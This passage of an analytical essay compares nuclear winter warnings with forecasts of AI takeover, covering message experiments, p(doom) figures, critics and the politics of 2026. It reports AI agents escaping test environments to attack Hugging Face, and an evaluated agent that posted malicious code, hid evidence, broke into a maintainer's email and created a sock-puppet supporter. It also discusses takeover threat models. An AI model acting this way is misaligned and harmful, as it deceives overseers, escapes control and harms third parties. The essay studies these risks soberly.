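The estimate that "land temperatures would fall to −25°C" is a claim about the world that other scientists can check, unlike a tactic such as blocking a road or a demand such as abolishing nuclear weapons. Someone who dislikes a blockade can still support a moderate group that took no part in it. But a severe forecast and a milder one often come from similar models and data, and sometimes from the same people, so a reader who learns that the severe forecast was wrong has some reason to doubt the milder one.

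A milder forecast could still seem more credible by contrast with an extreme one. After hearing about −25°C, a reader might find a 12°C July easy to believe. But in 1986 Seitz used the milder "autumn" results against the whole theory. This is only one case, and no experiment on radical flanks has settled how people treat a moderate estimate that follows an extreme one.

### Warnings about artificial intelligence

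Some researchers who study present harms from AI, such as discrimination and misinformation, worry that talk of extinction distracts from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they compared people who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat with people who read other AI headlines or none. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. Participants remained more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

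A warning can raise concern without leading anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to act, for example by contacting a representative or signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

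Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, where they came fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues had no obvious reason to want existential risk to score poorly, because they consider the risks real and are looking for ways to build support for policies that would reduce them.

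The method ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still persuade people. The test had no control group that saw no messages, and nobody checked whether respondents later signed or wrote anything. It therefore supports advice about which message to choose first. It does not show that extinction warnings backfire, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that such warnings do raise concern.

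Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience of an AI takeover. The message test did not compare these explanations. The first is also hard to reconcile with the higher scores for messages about weapons of mass destruction, which concern death on a large scale just as messages about existential risk do.

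The third explanation bears on the comparison with nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the film *The Day After* affected public opinion in 1983, but argue that nuclear war was not abstract to its audience. People had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This argument is plausible for fire and blast, but nobody had lived through a nuclear winter, and Sagan had to explain it through volcanoes, dust storms and failed harvests. If familiarity matters, nuclear winter probably gained from its link to a danger people already feared. Forecasts of AI takeover have no equivalent past event to draw on.

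### Officials, opponents and later corrections

Nearly all of these studies sample the general public, but officials decide how many weapons to build. Logan, a political scientist at Tufts University, argues that the public and national security elites differ over nuclear use partly because the public knows little about the subject and rarely thinks about it. An ordinary voter can learn something new from one minute with an infographic, but Weinberger or Perle would have learned very little, because both had heard the argument in detail and had an answer ready.

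Most of the experiments also leave out organised opponents. Scott Sagan (a political scientist, not the astronomer) and Benjamin Valentino addressed this by showing Americans arguments for using nuclear weapons alongside arguments against. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments* (2025), they found that most messages had "only modest and reversible effects". One argument held up better: the warning that American use would set a precedent and make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons in future. In CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Valentino says that counterarguments largely cancelled the effects of the other messages.

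Scott Sagan and Valentino propose that a message works best if it is new to the audience, matters to them and survives rebuttal. They tested arguments about law, military effectiveness and precedent, but not nuclear winter. Nuclear winter should do well on novelty, since so few people know about it. It may do worse against rebuttal, because an opponent can cite the 2018 Los Alamos study, which found no nuclear winter. Ingram's participants read opposing views about retaliation but no argument that the famine estimate was wrong, so the three-point drop might shrink in a real debate.

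The nuclear winter argument ran for years in newspapers, on television and in Congress, while a typical experiment lasts a few minutes and measures the response immediately. Van Sebille and colleagues expect a single text to have very little effect after weeks or years, but note that the public hears from climate scientists again and again. Repeated warnings might slowly build support, or people might get used to them.

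Being wrong in public is even harder to reproduce in an experiment. The closest experiments come from weather forecasting. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice from a computer. Volunteers who had seen more false alarms tended to follow the advice less, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Giving volunteers the probability of freezing temperatures improved both their compliance and their decisions.

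Those volunteers learned the next morning whether the forecast was right. With nuclear winter, the public had only revised models and had to decide whether a revision reflected honest work or earlier exaggeration. An experiment could imitate this by giving one group a severe estimate and another a range, telling both some months later that the likely outcome is milder, and then measuring whom they trust and whether they still want the policy.

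## Catastrophic AI risk estimates since 2023 and the nuclear winter comparison

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability, so anyone who thought extinction was possible could sign. Ehrlich and his co-authors similarly gave no probability when they agreed in 1983 that human extinction "cannot be excluded". Many AI researchers have since put a number on the risk, which makes their claims easier to compare and criticise.

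### Surveys and individual forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Another group of respondents was asked about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many respondents probably had no settled figure in mind and were influenced by the wording.

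Superforecasters are people with a strong record on ordinary forecasting questions. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The two groups argued for months without their estimates coming much closer.

AI has advanced much since then, and some recent forecasts are higher and cover much shorter periods. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several under the insiders' shorthand "p(doom)". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes another from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-year figure in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026)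 reports a longer-term one.

| Forecaster | Estimate | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "Doom" | None given |
| Elon Musk, head of SpaceXAI | About 20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | "Doom" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
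| Paul Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year |
| Paul Christiano | Near 50% | AI takeover, if AI companies take no proactive steps | Three years |

Averaging these figures would make no sense because, as Axios notes, some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

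Christiano's forecast is notable because it is recent, fairly specific, and more pessimistic than his earlier views. He helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

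On 9 November 2026 Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition does not require everyone to die.

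A week later, Patel (2026) asked Christiano for a figure in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*. Christiano answered that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) gives this as a single number, though Christiano's words would also fit 6 percent. Christiano added that the risk would be significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without precautions, and that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of controlling it.

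These figures are roughly consistent. If full-speed development carries a 15 percent risk of takeover within a year, all of it from superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-third chance of arriving, then it must escape control in about 45 percent of the cases where it arrives. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control it. The three-year figure is higher than a steady risk would produce, since 10 percent a year adds up to only about 27 percent over three years, so either the risk grows or it depends heavily on whether the companies act.

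### A probability judgement and a physical projection

TTAPS started with an amount of smoke and used physics to calculate how far the temperature would fall. Other teams could put the same amount of smoke into different models and compare the results, and several did so within three years. TTAPS described what would follow a war but did not estimate how likely the war was.

Christiano's 10 percent is a judgement that combines the chances that companies build superintelligence, that they fail to control it and that nobody stops it in time. It doesn't come from an equation that another researcher could rerun. Axios reports that Hinton, who gives a figure himself, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

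Estimating the total risk from nuclear winter also requires a judgement of this kind, because somebody has to estimate the chance of a war. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, mention a 2013 study that put the odds of a nuclear war having occurred between 1945 and 2011 at 61 percent. They add that we may never know the true odds. Sagan could leave out the chance of war because nearly everyone already agreed that a nuclear war was possible, and the new claim was about what the smoke would do afterwards. AI forecasters have no such agreement, because the main dispute is whether anyone will build a system that people cannot control.

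It is also hard to show that a probability is wrong. Suppose someone considers it equally likely that the risk of takeover is 10 percent a year and that it is 1 percent a year. If a year passes without a takeover, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the higher figure is right:

0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

After one year without a catastrophe, confidence in the higher figure falls from 50 to 48 percent. At that rate, the lower figure would become ten times as likely as the higher one after 24 such years. The Kuwait forecast of 1991 was much easier to check, because it concerned smoke that aircraft could measure within months.

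Some parts of an AI forecast are easier to test. By November 2027 it should be clear whether anyone has built superintelligence. If no one has, that would count only modestly against Christiano, who put the chance at one in three. But if a forecaster gives many such probabilities, others can score the record.

### Two uses of the comparison

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack compared AI with nuclear winter in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2024. They objected that the 2023 statement and similar warnings equated AI with the immediate effects of nuclear weapons. They thought AI was more like a nuclear winter, in which damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. Their examples were disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media, which were already causing harm. They also feared that all-or-nothing thinking about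 AI could repeat some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack were comparing kinds of risk, and did not claim that AI forecasters would lose credibility as Sagan had or that AI warnings would turn out to be exaggerated. Their analogy fits gradual harms well, but it fits the AI takeover Christiano describes less well because he expects a rapid change after which people could no longer recover control.

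Ben Landau-Taylor uses nuclear winter to question the credibility of AI warnings. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium in April 2026, he places both in a series of popular predictions that technology will destroy civilisation. In his account, intellectuals first describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Popularisers then move from claiming that the disaster is possible to claiming that it is coming soon, losing the original caveats. After waiting twenty or thirty years, the public gradually loses interest.

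This describes *Parade* fairly well, where "could conceivably" became "would". Landau-Taylor is less fair to the science of nuclear winter. He says the models have not held up, citing Kuwait and the 2017 Canadian wildfires, whose smoke reached the stratosphere but dissipated faster than the models predicted. The 2017 fires also showed that smoke from a large fire can get that high, which the Kuwaiti smoke had not. He does not mention that later studies strengthened the prediction of famine.

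Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction has to be judged on its technical merits. The pattern he describes is therefore a reason to read an AI forecast closely, especially the step from "possible" to "soon", but it cannot show that the forecast is wrong.

### Comparing the two cases

The nuclear winter argument runs from burning cities to failed harvests. Scientists can study each step separately, and most of the steps involve familiar physics. The argument for an AI takeover runs from more capable AI to systems with goals that nobody intended, then to systems that act on those goals, and then to every attempt to stop them failing. Several of these steps involve machines that do not yet exist and people who will react to what they see. Errors compound in both arguments. If an AI takeover needs four things to happen and each has a 50 percent chance given the ones before it, the total probability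 is about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 41 percent.

No safe experiment could reproduce a nuclear winter, and studying wildfires and burning oil wells can test only single steps of the argument. AI developers and outside evaluators can test every new model before a catastrophe occurs, and accidents have provided more evidence. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of their secure testing environments, reached the internet and together attacked Hugging Face, a code-hosting site (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026).

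Christiano described another case in Toronto, which Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. During an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers got in the way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done. It also broke into a maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code.

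These incidents are good evidence that current agents sometimes deceive people to complete a task, which is one step in the argument that AI could take over. They do not show that an agent would seek power for its own purposes or could keep it against determined opposition. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause a loss of human control. An opinion article in China Daily (2026) goes further, saying that people who infer a risk of extinction from chatbot incidents attribute "insidious agency" to a program that merely follows its design. That is a reasonable reply to cases in which a chatbot flattered or encouraged a troubled user, but it is less convincing for the GitHub case, because nobody designed the agent to invent a supporter.

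As with the Kuwait fires, evidence from small cases may not apply to large ones. AI much more capable than today's may differ from current agents, for better or worse. But evaluators can repeat their tests as AI systems become more capable, whereas nuclear winter researchers can't run experiments with increasingly large city fires.

Sagan gained fame and supported disarmament, but he had no financial interest in nuclear winter. Many of the people who warn about AI build and sell it. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies delay regulation by pointing to future dangers, as tobacco companies did by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that several executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but none observed it. In his account, talk of extinction drew politicians' attention away from documented problems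 such as discrimination and deepfakes.

Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* added that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and competition between nations. This danger has no close parallel in the 1980s, because the warning that soot could freeze continents gave no government a reason to want more soot. Investors and generals who hear that AI could overpower everyone also learn how powerful it might be. Landau-Taylor writes that early warnings about superintelligence inspired Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to create the companies now building advanced AI.

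But self-interest does not explain all of the warnings. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He said executives soften their language in public. Amodei asked for slower development, and share prices fell at the prospect of a slower AI build-out. Critics can reply that established companies would benefit from rules that keep out new competitors, and that these companies have kept building at full speed. As with the weapons laboratories and the disarmament foundations, a reader who knows who benefits can better judge which claims to check.

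Hoes and Gilardi found in an experiment that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce the public's concern about immediate harms, which is some evidence against the charge of distraction. But they did not test legislators, the people Kayser-Bril has in mind.

Sagan wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to give up more than 90 percent of their nuclear weapons. Christiano asks AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least several months and perhaps a year. He argues that if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary that had stolen its methods might race ahead. His request depends less on his estimate of takeover risk than Sagan's did on the threshold for nuclear winter, because a government worried about espionage could support it even if the risk of takeover were 1 percent. Unlike deep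 cuts in warheads, however, a pause would delay benefits that people want from better AI.

**Whether the danger needs a deliberate act.** A nuclear winter usually begins with somebody's decision to launch weapons, although a malfunction could also start a war. Sagan hoped that leaders who knew a first strike was suicidal would hold back. An AI takeover, as Christiano describes it, needs nobody to choose a catastrophe. Developers could cause one while pursuing ordinary commercial and military aims, each believing that their own system was under control. A warning has to persuade them that the work itself is dangerous, which is harder than persuading a president not to start a war. (The misuse of AI to make weapons does require a deliberate act, and is closer to the nuclear case.)

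Three-dimensional models reduced the nuclear winter forecasts of cold on land within a few years, and the difference between −20°C and 12°C was easy to see. AI forecasts seldom fail so openly. Landau-Taylor complains that careful forecasters speak only of scenarios and so are "never publicly proven wrong". He cites *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025. Its team later stressed that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032. The distinction is legitimate and had been in a footnote from the start, but many readers had seen only the title.

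### Crying wolf and speaking plainly

Critics often accuse AI forecasters of raising false alarms. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, calls the fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of famine in the 1960s and of unsustainable population in the 1970s. He worries that exaggerated fear will lead to bad laws. He considers nuclear war the only technological danger that was ever truly existential.

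The boy in the fable repeated the same false alarm, but most of the predictions on Lewis's list came from people other than those warning about AI and concerned other subjects, so they are weak evidence about AI. A fairer criticism would cite AI forecasts that named a date and failed. Few prominent ones have done so, partly because many forecasters avoid dates, which is itself a reason to criticize them. Lewis also weakens his case by dismissing extinction claims about AI while accepting them about nuclear weapons, because extinction was the nuclear winter claim that later research supported least.

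Another criticism, made in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, is that unknowns grow so quickly over time that planning around remote AI risks is impractical. That objection had more force against forecasts about later decades than it does against Christiano's, which covers a single year.

Huw Price and Matthew Connelly replied to Nature's editorial in *Nature and the Machines* (July 2023). They argue that an influential journal should consider what happens if it is wrong, and that Nature had failed to do so. If the journal dismisses a real danger, the loss could be far greater than if it takes a false one seriously. This is a good reason not to dismiss the question, but like Jonathan Schell's argument about extinction, it does not show how large the danger is or which policy would reduce it.

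Nate Soares wants people to speak much more bluntly about AI danger. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose arguments Landau-Taylor credits with shaping the most organised AI activism. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so a person who sounds ashamed of a belief invites others to dismiss it. As evidence, he describes seeking endorsements for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

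That response is better than a reader might expect, but seven people are a small sample, and people who agree to read a book may already be sympathetic. Soares also reports that members of Congress praised the book in private but would not endorse it in public. They evidently thought that being associated with a blunt warning would do them some harm.

Soares's account of California's SB 1047 shows how hard it is to learn from such cases. The bill would have required AI companies, roughly, to file annual safety reports, and the governor vetoed it. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the veto, one drafter concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary industry regulation because it wasn't explicit enough about extinction. He concedes that the evidence "didn't actually discriminate"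 between their views, a problem people also face when they argue about Sagan's influence.

Soares asks speakers to state plainly what they believe, which is different from causing as much alarm as they can. Someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent should say 10 percent. By that standard, Sagan's call for deep cuts was admirably direct, but the population forecast in *Parade* was too certain. Some readers of Soares's essay also objected that people suspect a trick when they hear about a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. Soares agreed and said that anyone who believes the danger is substantial should not argue from a tiny chance.

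### The political record of 2026

Within three months, governments took AI risk more seriously after hearing dire warnings, and officials also became more dismissive. The first response would be expected if such warnings help a cause, and the second if they discredit the people who make them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and he and two Anthropic researchers say AI could cause human extinction |
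| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development; Altman and Musk then agree |
| 13 September | President Trump says "we can put guardrails" on AI but blames "negative forces" for the warnings |
| 14 September | Trump calls the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax |
| 9 November | Reuters reports that Trump is open to guardrails |
| 19 November | Trump tells foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" |
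| November | An essay in the Chinese Communist Party's journal *Qiushi* warns of a possible threat to human survival |
| 23 November | UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls for a global framework on AI risks within a year |

Events in September offer plenty of evidence for the hypothesis that warnings backfire. Trump called the fear of AI even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump's adviser David Sacks had described AI alarm as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest warnings were a coordinated operation tied to the election. Russell Seitz treated nuclear winter in much the same way in 1986.

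The events of November favour the other hypothesis. According to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), the president accepted that AI carried risks. The *Qiushi* essay warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Al Jazeera reported that Guterres wanted independent oversight.

Neither reading is sound, because there was no clear change in Trump's position. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him accepting guardrails in principle the day before he called the danger a hoax. Ten days after the Reuters report, he rejected robust regulation in remarks reported by Bloomberg. His main concern throughout was that the United States might lose its lead over China. He had also revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025,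 so the warnings of September 2026 cannot explain why he opposed regulation.

ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions other developments in the same weeks, including the attack on Hugging Face, falling share prices and the political problem that AI had become before the November elections. Voters were angry about the land, water and electricity that data centres used. Any of these might lead a politician to accept some guardrails without ever believing a forecast of extinction.

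Trump was also responding to several messages at once. The executives who asked for a slower pace were less extreme than the researchers who spoke of extinction, but he attacked them in his posts as well. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He might have been just as angry if the same request had come with a milder forecast.

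On 13 September, China's minister of state security wrote that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order, and he singled out American models for their hacking abilities. China would have this fear of other countries even if nobody had predicted an AI takeover. Guterres was calling for international oversight amid all of these events, so his statement doesn't show how much effect the direst estimates had either.

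A historian would need the same kind of evidence to find that effect as for Reagan and Gorbachev, and three months of public statements cannot provide it. Statements also may not change policy. Weinberger accepted that nuclear winter was possible but left American policy as it was, and a president who says that AI risks can be managed may do the same.

### Lessons for AI forecasters

AI forecasters can take some practical advice from the 1980s, although each piece of it has a serious difficulty.

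AI forecasters should separate the worst case from the central estimate. In the 1980s the public combined the biologists' worst case with the TTAPS baseline, and critics later used the milder results against the whole theory. Forecasters can avoid some of this by giving separate probabilities for a loss of control, mass deaths and extinction, and by stating the conditions for each. Christiano partly does this when he distinguishes a year with precautions from a year without them.

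An AI takeover either happens or doesn't, so it has no middle estimate as temperature does. If the risk is 10 percent, the most likely outcome is no takeover, and a government that planned only for that outcome would ignore the whole danger. Beard and Bronson count modelling extreme scenarios among the practices that help to reduce existential risk. Forecasters should therefore still publish the worst case, with its own probability, but not present it as the forecast.

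They should also publish their reasoning before they start campaigning. The *Parade* article appeared almost eight weeks before the *Science* paper, and even then Seitz complained that 136 pages of supporting data were missing. Sceptics have the same duty. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, an online review, notes that the data and code behind the Los Alamos study are not easily available, so independent researchers cannot reproduce its milder result. In September 2026 the Anthropic researchers gave their warnings in short social media posts. VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models, but admitted that such vague warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

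AI forecasters have two excuses that Sagan lacked. A slow review could finish too late if the danger may arrive within a year, and the evidence may be dangerous to publish. When the evaluation group METR examined Anthropic's internal data for a November 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Giving outside evaluators access to confidential data is a partial remedy, as the classified briefings were for the National Academies. But the public then has to trust the evaluators, and a company can still decide what they may publish.

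A policy should not depend on a single threshold. Sagan's target for arms cuts lost its justification when Thompson and Schneider found no sharp threshold, even though fewer warheads would still have meant less smoke. Some AI proposals have a similar weakness. In 2023 The Future Society, a research organisation, used training computation to define a class of systems that might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit and no catastrophe had followed, which gave critics an easy example of a false alarm.

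A threshold can also make anything below it seem acceptable. In May 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked experts whether studying limited nuclear wars, too small to cause a nuclear winter, might make the use of the weapons more likely.

Yet laws need definite limits, because a company must know whether a rule applies to its model and an inspector cannot enforce a gradual increase in risk. Legislators can reduce the problem by using several measures, such as tested abilities and security as well as computation, and by revising them regularly. They should present a limit as a practical starting point for regulation, without claiming that everything below it is safe.

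Finally, forecasters should say in advance what would change their estimate. Jastrow could present the milder results as proof of deception partly because Sagan had not told *Parade* readers how much the answer might change with better models. Constantin reports that Christiano attributed his higher estimate to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to METR's findings about the speed of progress at Anthropic. He could also say what would lower it, such as a year of slower progress, or evaluations in which more capable agents deceived people less often.

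In his September essay, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". By September 2027, evaluators should be able to judge whether agents have come anywhere near that ability, even if no swarm has attempted a takeover.

Companies may train their models to pass an announced test without making them safer, and the clearest sign of danger may come too late to be useful. Opponents with strong political motives would probably exploit any revision, as the Marshall Institute did. Forecasters should still tell the public now that even if the risk of takeover really is 10 percent a year, the most likely result is a year without one. They will look more honest if they say this before November 2027 than if they first mention it afterwards.
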